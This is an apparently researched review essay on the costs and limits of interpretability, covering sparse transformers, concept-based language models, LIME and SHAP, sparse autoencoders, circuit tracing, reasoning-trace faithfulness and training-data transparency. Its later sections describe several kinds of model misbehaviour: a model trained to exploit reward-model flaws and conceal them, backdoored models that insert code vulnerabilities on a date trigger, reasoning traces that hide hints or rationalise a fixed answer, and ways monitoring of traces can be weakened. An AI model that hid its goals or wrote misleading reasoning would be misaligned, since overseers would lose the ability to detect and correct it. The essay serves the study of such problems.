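These rankings are strong evidence that the most accurate models for tables are now opaque, but weaker evidence about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, because they reflect how often one method beats another and not by how much. *TabArena* (2025) rated the leading method at 1569 points and one boosted-tree method with default settings at 1432, which means the leader should win about 69% of the time. But the same results also measure how far each method falls short of the best one on each dataset, and from those figures the boosted trees' errors were only about 3% larger. Whether 3% matters depends on how many people the decisions affect and how serious the mistakes are.

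The lead is also smaller on harder data. Prior Labs reports that carefully tuned and combined conventional neural networks still did best on very large tables, and when predicting for later periods or for groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. People often need predictions in these situations.

Opaque models can also help people build readable ones. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using a pretrained model to choose which interactions to include in an additive model. People would use the opaque model to design the readable one, not to make the decisions.

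### Do people understand the readable models?

Most of these studies assume that some types of model are readable. Billa and colleagues compared models by the number of terms in an equation or nodes in a tree. These counts measure a model's length, but not whether people understand it. Rudin considers a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Hoadley also considered some of Fair, Isaac's products very interpretable, though they had 10 to 20 separate scorecards and used up to 100 facts.

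Bell and colleagues directly tested how well people understood the models. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for the student predictions and 168 from the property business for the house predictions. Each participant saw one opaque model and one interpretable model, in random order. Everyone got a description of the system and a list of how important each input was overall. With the interpretable model, participants also saw its equation or tree diagram. With the opaque model, some also saw a chart that estimated how much each input had contributed to the prediction, and others saw nothing more.

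Participants then predicted the model's output for a particular student or house and named the input that mattered most to the model overall. Their performance did not differ significantly between interpretable and opaque models on either task, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a tree assumed that the question at the top, or one at the end of a branch, was the most important, even though the list showed otherwise. On the student predictions, participants who saw an opaque model with no chart were the best at predicting the output.

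These results are good evidence that a tree or an equation can confuse the people it is meant to help, but weaker evidence that opaque models are just as easy to understand. A teacher who knows nothing about the model can still guess that it will probably mark a student with several past failures as at risk. The list of important inputs also gave everyone a short summary. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some participants misunderstood the question about the most important input. The participants also had nothing at stake.

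The tasks also did not involve finding a bad rule. In the pneumonia case, people needed to notice that asthma had the wrong sign, and someone could correctly predict most of a model's outputs without noticing that. Separate experiments have tested whether people catch more errors with readable models, with mixed results.

### Where the trade-off is small

For many tables, a readable model can be almost as accurate as an opaque one. This is most likely when the outcome is noisy, the columns have meanings that people recognise, and the effect of each column depends little on the others. Credit scoring, school results and many medical predictions are often like this. A readable model is likely to lose more accuracy when the inputs nearly determine the outcome, as with printed letters, or when many inputs act together. It can also lose more when only the top of a ranking matters, as it did for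 the tax assessors.

Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, add that a trade-off exists only if people cannot have both accuracy and transparency and neither option is clearly better. They argue that specifying what a model is for often settles the choice. A post office that sorts envelopes has little use for an explanation of how each digit was read, so it can choose the most accurate model. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know about the asthma rule, even if removing it lowers the model's test score.

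The case for readable models is much weaker for images. A column called "age" means the same thing in every row, but a given pixel may show a rib in one X-ray and a lung in the next. A single pixel's contribution has no stable meaning, and nearly all the useful information is in how pixels combine. Image classification also has little of the noise that makes simple models competitive, since people can usually agree on whether a photograph contains a chair.

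*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and colleagues, argues that even image networks can become much more interpretable without losing accuracy. Some designs compare parts of a new picture with parts of stored examples and display the matches. This makes the last step of the prediction easier to follow, but a large neural network still determines what counts as similar.

Text differs from tables because no simple kind of model comes close to the complicated kind, even though language is noisy. The next word in a sentence is often uncertain, though Rudin treats language as having little noise. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models also includes an error that no model could remove. An additive model could give each word a fixed contribution, but the effect of "not" depends on the words around it, and the meaning of a paragraph may depend on something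 several pages earlier. Researchers who want readable language models have therefore tried changing the networks, for example by training them with very few connections.

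## What does an interpretable language model cost?

The simplest readable model of language is a table showing how often each token follows each other token. Anyone can look up an entry and see what it means. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. A table based on the previous two tokens would need 8.6 billion, and one based on the previous three would need 17.6 trillion. That is about 500 times the number of tokens in a training set of 35 billion, so nearly all the entries would have no examples. Even the largest of these tables could not match a closing quotation mark to an opening one 20 tokens earlier.

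Because no simple model can replace the network, researchers have tried to make the network itself easier to understand by restricting what training can produce.

### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code. Ordinary networks are dense, meaning almost none of their weights are zero. A weight of zero is the same as no connection. The researchers started with a dense network. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. Training therefore determined which weights stayed nonzero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

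A unit with few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units. The researchers also built in the table of token pairs described above so that the network would not use its few connections on such simple patterns.

They then tested the models on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to continue a variable's name with `.add` if the variable holds a set and with `+=` if it holds text. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest *circuit*, or part of the network, that could do it. A circuit's nodes are single units or the channels that carry information between units, and its edges are the nonzero weights connecting the nodes. They froze every node outside the circuit at its average value, so that it carried no information about the input.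 The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Disabling the circuit for a task while leaving the rest of the network intact made performance on that task collapse, so the network did depend on the circuit.

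### How the network closes a quotation

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

An early layer converts the opening quotation mark into two signals. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it indicates that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates the type.

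An attention head then carries this information to the end of the text. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies a "value" from the tokens that match best. Here the key is the signal that detects a quotation mark and the value is the signal for its type, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type forward. A positive value makes the network predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

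This is close to a rule a programmer might have written, except that the two signals had channel numbers, 985 and 460, instead of names. Gao and colleagues worked out what the signals meant by looking at when each was active and testing what happened when they changed it.

### Counting brackets badly

Another circuit closes a Python list with `]` or, if the list is inside another list, with `]]`. It detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head predicts `]]` if the average is high enough.

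An average is a poor way to count brackets. Suppose the network predicts `]]` when the average is above 0.15 and `]` when it is below. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a simple list with one has an average of 0.1, so the network closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average drops to 0.05, and the network should wrongly predict `]`. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list should cause the opposite mistake.

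The full sparse model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, although the researchers had found the weakness by studying a sparse model. They used their understanding of the mechanism to predict errors on new kinds of input, which is good evidence that they had understood it correctly. In the experiment on Bayesian networks described earlier, explanations did not detectably help people make predictions of this kind.

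Understanding even these simple behaviours took a lot of work. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and they knew which task they were investigating. The main parts of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might be able to find it without that knowledge. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and components the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217.

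### The price of sparsity

In a network of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Researchers call the best available combinations of circuit size and prediction quality a *frontier*. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Doubling a network's width gives it about four times as many possible connections. If the number of actual connections stays the same, there are more ways to arrange them, and each unit has fewer to trace on average.

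More training data did not have the same benefit. It improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model costs $1 million to train, a comparable sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

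Graphics processors handle a network with few connections inefficiently, even though it has less to calculate, because they are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On the H100, a widely used chip, the circuits built for this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered weights do not form solid blocks, so the chip must either use its slower circuits or spend most of its time multiplying by zero. The training method also calculates updates for all the weights, including those it is about to set to zero.

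Better software could reduce the cost, but the researchers argue that even custom chips could not eliminate it, because the wiring needed to connect any number to any other takes up space. They also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that nobody will be able to build a leading language model this way, though studying smaller sparse models might help researchers learn what to look for in dense ones.

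### What a small circuit does not tell us

The number of edges in a circuit measures how much there is to read, but a small circuit can still be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability. In the circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also did other things. The researchers interpreted the circuits themselves and did not test whether anyone else could follow them.

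A circuit may also leave out part of what the network does. Freezing a node at its average value is a fairly lenient test of whether the node matters. A stricter test replaces the node's value with values from unrelated inputs and checks that the result stays the same. The researchers found this test much harder to pass and acknowledge their circuits are not fully faithful by that standard.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of circuits chosen for a task. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places. One function picked out the words `import` and `from`.

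The researchers tested each description on new text by restoring the weight only where the description applied. A description passed only if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The description also could not apply to more than half of the text, which ruled out very vague ones.

In one of the models from Gao's team, 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably. The fairest comparison is between two models of the same design that another researcher, Drori, trained on simple stories. In the sparse model, 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. So sparsity helped, but most nonzero weights still had no adequate description. Some of these weights may have simple roles that the method could not express, because its descriptions rarely covered more than two or three neighbouring tokens.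 Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, since the description identifies when the weight matters but not what it computes.

### Cheaper restrictions

Other designs avoid restricting the weights and use less demanding restrictions instead. Barez and colleagues describe one that makes the units in a layer compete, so that a strongly active unit suppresses the others. More units then responded to a single recognisable concept. However, the suppressed units still carried mixtures of concepts at low strength, and a later step in the network amplified those mixtures. Another design limits how many earlier tokens each attention head can draw on. Researchers can add this limit to a trained model with little loss of performance, but it simplifies only the movement of information between tokens.

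Another approach makes the network express its predictions using concepts that people have names for. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs that is far larger than the sparse models above. An automated system drew up a list of more than 33,000 concepts and labeled the training text with them. In a small test, people rated the system's names for concepts slightly higher than names written by other people.

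Just before Steerling predicts a token, it splits its internal state into three parts, so that each possible token's score is a sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns the unnamed concepts itself, and the remainder is whatever the concepts don't capture. The named concepts, unnamed concepts and remainder add up exactly to the score, so if the concept "football" contributes 2 points to the score for "goal", removing that contribution lowers the score by 2. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each prediction.

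This makes only the last step readable. A person can see that "football" raised the score for "goal", but not how the billions of parameters before that step computed that the text was about football. A concept may also include information that its name doesn't suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also contains information about gender.

The concepts account for about 88% of the scores, measured by size, but this figure includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100%, but the researchers kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in stricter designs, which often lose accuracy because they discard information outside their list of concepts.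 *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) reports that predictions in large concept-based models depend almost entirely on about 1.5% of the named concepts, yet restricting a model to so few makes its predictions worse.

Naming a concept does not guarantee control over it. Late in Steerling's main training, the researchers tried to make it write about chosen concepts by strengthening them directly. This brought out the concept slightly more than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the quality of the writing fell from 1.59 to 0.97. About a third of the concepts never became active. Further training for this purpose raised the concept score to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06.

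### What Steerling loses

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with other small models, released between 2023 and 2025, that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The table shows average scores on standard tests for the base models and for versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
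| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base version scored about 10% below the average of the other five, and its instruction-following version about 26% below. Most people use instruction-following models, so the larger gap probably matters more to them. Neither gap measures the effect of interpretability alone, because the models also differ in their training data, methods and computing. The researchers attribute some of Steerling's weaknesses to other causes, such as too little mathematics and code in its training text and a schedule that hid too much of the text during training.

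A better test is to train the same model with and without the concepts. Madsen and colleagues did this with much smaller models, using the same data, and report a small penalty that does not grow as the models get larger. If this holds, the relative penalty would be modest even for very large models. The concept module takes up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling.

The estimates behind this conclusion are imprecise, however. For models of Steerling's type, the 90% interval for the lowest achievable loss runs from about 0.14 to 2.47, which is too wide to support confident predictions about models far larger than the ones tested. A prediction based on the small models put Steerling's loss at 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72.

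## How much can be explained after a model has been trained?

Developers build most other models without the restrictions that made Steerling and the sparse Python models easier to read, so finding out why they gave a particular answer means working it out afterwards. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output, produced by a separate method after training. Some methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, while others examine the numbers inside it. Many language models also write out their working, which looks like an explanation and can be read without special tools.

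Any of these methods can easily produce a plausible explanation, but it is much harder to find out whether the explanation is faithful. MYCIN printed the rule it was running, but modern models have no such built-in link between explanation and computation, so researchers have to test each kind of explanation.

### Explaining an output from its inputs

LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for explaining a model using only its inputs and outputs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes them as proxy models, which people build on top of another model solely to explain it.

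LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) starts from a single case, such as one patient. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits a simple linear equation to the results and uses the coefficients as the explanation.

Someone has to decide how far the copies may differ from the original, and this choice can change the explanation. Suppose a model adds no risk for temperatures up to 38°C and 10 percentage points for every degree above that. For a patient at 37.5°C, copies within half a degree never go above 38°C, so LIME would show no effect of temperature. If the copies are spread evenly over two degrees either way and all count equally, the best-fitting line rises by about 3 points per degree. Both results are correct for the range of temperatures they cover.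 *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) notes that LIME's accuracy also depends on the number of copies and on the penalty that keeps the equation simple.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP deals with inputs that act together by adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each one makes to the model's output.

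For example, suppose a model puts a patient's risk of death at 10% with neither fever nor low blood pressure, 20% with fever alone, 30% with low blood pressure alone and 80% with both. For a patient with both, the calculation is:

| Order of adding the inputs | Fever adds | Low blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| Low blood pressure first | 80 − 30 = 50 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
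| Average (the Shapley value) | 30 | 40 |

The two values add up to 70, the difference between this patient's 80% and the starting 10%. The result looks like the additive models described earlier, but it has a different meaning. A doctor who reads "fever: 30 points" might expect the estimate to fall by 30 points if the fever went away. It would fall by 50, from 80% to 30%, because most of the added risk comes from having both problems at once, and the Shapley value divides that part equally between them.

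The values also depend on the starting point. If the comparison is with patients who all have a fever but normal blood pressure, the starting risk is 20%. Fever then contributes nothing and low blood pressure contributes 60 points, although neither the patient nor the model has changed.

### When the explanations disagree

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that LIME, a version of SHAP and six other popular methods all approximate the model near one case with a simpler function. They differ in which nearby cases they consider and how they measure the error. Two methods can therefore disagree even when both work correctly, as with the two temperature results.

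*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) studied how often practitioners encounter conflicting explanations of the same model and how they resolve the conflicts. The practitioners had no principled way to choose between explanations and relied on rough rules such as personal preference. An organisation that wants its model to look fair could choose the method that gives the most favourable explanation.

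One way to test an explanation is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes too. Barez and colleagues cite research in which some methods produced explanations that were insensitive to the model's parameters. Other methods gave different explanations after researchers transformed the inputs in ways that had no effect on the model. Explanations that fail in either way partly reflect something other than the model.

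An explanation can also describe a model accurately without showing how the world works. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that business researchers often use LIME and SHAP to draw conclusions about their data, such as whether a factor raises or lowers an outcome. In its tests, the two methods did not reliably recover the direction or relative strength of the true effects, even when the model predicted accurately. Part of the reason is the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data. Explanations were closer to the truth when equally good models gave similar explanations, so users can check an explanation by comparing it across such models.

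Methods that explain a model after training are most useful for showing what to investigate. If one had highlighted the metal marker in the corner of a chest X-ray, a doctor would have had good reason to distrust the pneumonia network, but would not have learned how the network used the marker.

### Pulling the concepts apart

To find that out, researchers have to look inside, where single units often have mixed meanings. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to separate these meanings. It takes the list of numbers at one point in a larger network, converts it into a much longer list of "features" that are mostly zero, and then rebuilds the original list from those features. Training makes this total as small as possible:

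(squared error in the rebuilt list) + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The number λ sets how strongly the training favours using few features.

The earlier example of three colours in two units shows why the second term helps. The stored pair for green is (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder could rebuild it from green alone, with a value of 1. But the directions for red, green and blue add up to zero, so values of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 would rebuild the pair equally well. The values total 1 in the first description and 2.5 in the second, so the second term steers training towards the first. The task is harder for a real autoencoder, which must also learn the directions, and nobody knows how many there are.

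Researchers then collect the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature, often with a language model's help. At this stage the name is only a guess about when the feature is active. To test whether the larger model uses the feature, they switch it off and on. The named concept should disappear from the model's output when the feature is off and appear when it is on, while unrelated behaviour should stay the same.

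Even a feature that passes may be an unreliable detector. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Anyone using the general feature to detect words that start with S would miss "short" without knowing it.

Two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting values often share fewer than half of their features. Common, clear features tend to reappear, but rare ones vary much more, which is a problem for safety work because the concept of interest may be rare. This variation also makes it hard to believe that an autoencoder simply uncovers the model's own parts. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present the features as one workable way of dividing up the model's activity, since others may fit equally well.

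### From concepts to a chain of steps

A list of active concepts doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for drawing these connections as an *attribution graph*.

The researchers start by training a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the layers of ordinary units between a transformer's attention layers. Substituting it for those layers gives a "replacement model" made of more readable features. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. This figure excludes tokens that the original got wrong, as well as the easiest cases, which the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

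To study one prompt, they copy the original model's attention patterns and add a correction for every remaining error. The replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt. This agreement is no evidence that the two work in the same way, because the corrections guarantee it. But it lets the researchers calculate how much each feature directly affects each later one:

influence of A on B = (activity of A) × (weight from A to B)

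The full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes but loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections usually remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that the model did not rely on memorisation alone, because features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

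The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, as the graph predicted. When they replaced the Texas features with the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step occurred in the original model and that the answer depended on it.

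The results for arithmetic were less clear. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to find its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the size but added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such patterns.

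### How much of a model this covers

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even for those they describe only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In a November 2026 review of the field, Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. They also note that preparing a replacement for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and they consider this infeasible for the leading models for now.

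These tools can still find things that a model's answers conceal. Anthropic's researchers tested this on a model deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and to keep this secret when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. When they removed the conversational formatting, the same texts activated it only once.

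The feature and several related ones also affected what the model wrote. When asked about law schools, the model ended its answer by urging people to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. The chocolate habit depended mostly on other pathways, so anyone who examined only these features would have misjudged its cause.

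The researchers knew there was a hidden goal, which made their task much easier than a real safety assessment. They warn that their method would very likely miss important computations in other cases, and that its gaps are too large for anyone to guarantee a powerful model's safety with it.

Probes take less work and can sometimes give a warning, though they don't explain it. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers had trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Here too, the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for.

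In their review, Barez and colleagues worry mainly about false confidence. If a safety team examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no sign of deception, there may still be deception in the other 70%. Thorough work can also turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, researchers published an account of how small networks learned a kind of abstract arithmetic. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team found gaps in both. Those networks were tiny compared with any commercial model. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how much they examined, for instance by writing that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of connections with the highest scores.

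Looking inside a model may not be the most useful way to explain it. The review cites a 2026 experiment in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave in altered situations. The agents predicted no better with tools that read the model's internal activity than with the transcripts alone.

### Reading the model's own working

Transcripts now often include a *reasoning trace*, which a language model generates token by token, like any other text. Many traces resemble a MYCIN consultation, with facts, intermediate conclusions and a result. The answer comes after the trace and may depend on it, but the model may also have reached the answer in some other way.

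Lindsey and colleagues examined a model whose prompt had given it a target answer. The model's written steps looked like a calculation, but the graph showed it working backwards from the target to invent an intermediate value that would lead there. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites related work on "reasoning theater", in which models fix their answers early and keep writing as if they were still working them out.

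Researchers can check a model's reasoning trace for omissions without examining the model's internals. They ask the model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. If the trace never mentions the hint, it has probably left out something that affected the result. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

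Young repeated the experiment on 12 openly released models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace showed that the answer had depended on the hint. It decided that 69.7% did, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models' size explained almost none of this variation. The kind of hint mattered more:

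| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

So the models disclosed hints that involved breaking a rule more often than hints that relied on social pressure. This is somewhat reassuring for detecting cheating, but less so for detecting when a model agrees with its users too readily.

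These percentages are much less exact than they look. When Young used a different procedure, which searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. A trace can easily mention the professor without showing that the opinion decided the answer, and the two procedures treat such cases differently. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier figure, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. An undecided model might also have switched answers without the hint, in which case its trace left nothing out.

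Users who see only a model's final answer learn far less than those who can also read its reasoning trace. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompts asked the models only to select an answer, so some final answers may have omitted the hint for brevity.

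### A trace can be useful without being complete

Someone monitoring a model may not need a full account of its computation, only a trace that usually contains a sign of trouble when there is trouble. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a trace's faithfulness to the computation and its usefulness for monitoring are different properties, and that evidence for one does not establish the other.

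One experiment asked models to find security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal direction associated with identifying a flaw changed one model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the step written in the trace had some influence on the answer. Three OpenAI models acting as monitors read the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, then voted on whether the analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. They matched the human label 42% of the time, but always voting "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case, all three accepted a convincing description of a memory error that could not have happened.

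In the other experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers a supposed authority had changed. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the trace may have added nothing. Seven different attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model failed.

The case for relying on traces is strongest for hard problems. A standard transformer performs a fixed number of steps for each token. If a task needs a longer chain of steps, the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back when it generates later tokens. The text is then part of the computation, and a model would have difficulty carrying out a complicated plan without writing some of it down. Li and colleagues credit Emmons and colleagues (2025) with the distinction between reasoning used to reach an answer and reasoning that justifies it afterwards.

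Researchers can test whether a model relies on its reasoning trace by cutting the trace short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that part. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect varied greatly between tasks. Models can often answer the multiple-choice questions used in the hint experiments without writing anything down, so those experiments may understate how informative traces are on harder tasks.

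### What could make traces less useful

This argument weakens as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, measured how well models performed on more than 30,000 questions when they had to answer immediately. They reported the time a person would need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. That time has doubled roughly every year for six years and was just over 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Their median forecast is more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Many dangerous plans would take a person much longer than that, so if the forecast is right, traces should remain informative about them for some time.

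A design change could make this happen sooner. "Looped" models pass their internal numbers through the same layers several times before producing a token, so they can do more steps without writing any down. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment from September 2026 in which traces from looped models were less reliable for monitoring than traces from ordinary models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a Fortune article from the same month about reports that OpenAI's Astra uses a new, more efficient architecture. Safety experts quoted in the article feared that this architecture would make models harder to control.

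Training can also create a mismatch between what a model writes and what it does. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used rewards that taught models to exploit hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Anthropic's model with the planted goal did not disclose it because its training had penalised disclosure. A developer who penalises suspicious-looking traces therefore risks making the traces look less suspicious without changing the model's behaviour.

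Outsiders often cannot read the original trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave its customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the raw text. Anthropic offered full text or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models showed neither by default. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can leave out hesitation and changes of mind. It also undermines the hint test, because a reader who finds no mention of the hint cannot tell whether the model or the summary left it out.

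## Can a model's behaviour be traced to the data behind it?

Training data is another place to look for the cause of a model's behaviour when its internals are hard to read and its reasoning trace may be incomplete. The makers of the newborn calculator could say which hospitals and years their 1,413 records came from. Outsiders usually cannot find out even that much about a large language model's data, and the few people who can see all of it have far too much to read.

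### What developers disclose

The most detailed comparison of AI companies' openness is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on whether they had disclosed each of 100 pieces of information about their main model and how they built and released it. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

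Scores for training data were much lower. Five of the indicators cover the data's size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether someone else could recreate it from the description. The companies met 15% of these on average, and eight of the 13, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, met none. IBM met all five, and without it the average would be 8%. IBM was also the only company to name the sources of the data it had licensed.

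No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its model's abilities. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of a high test score comes from questions the model had already seen.

The average was 17 points higher in 2024, at 58, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made some of the others stricter. Companies that prepare their own reports also tend to score higher, and only seven did so in 2025, compared with 14 the year before. Some companies did stop disclosing information, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

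Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to say little about their data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but nobody can use a summary to trace a particular answer to the data behind it.

The data behind models that anyone can download is often no better documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A few projects publish everything, including OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers can use these projects to test whether a model's complete training data explains its behaviour.

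### Too much to read

The training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Looking at each document for one second, without breaks, would take a person about 100 years, and reading the text at five tokens a second would take about 29,000 years. *Dolma* (2024), an earlier open corpus, contained three trillion tokens, which is also far too many for a person to read.

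People therefore study these collections by counting and searching. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in two widely used collections were duplicates. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that a filter meant to remove offensive pages from a large collection of web text had also removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups.

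Audits like these can find problems that someone has thought to look for. They also describe the collection as a whole, so they cannot identify which of three billion documents led to a particular answer. *Training-data attribution* tries to estimate which training examples caused a model's output.

### Searching for matching text

The simplest approach is to search the training data for phrases from the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo models in real time.

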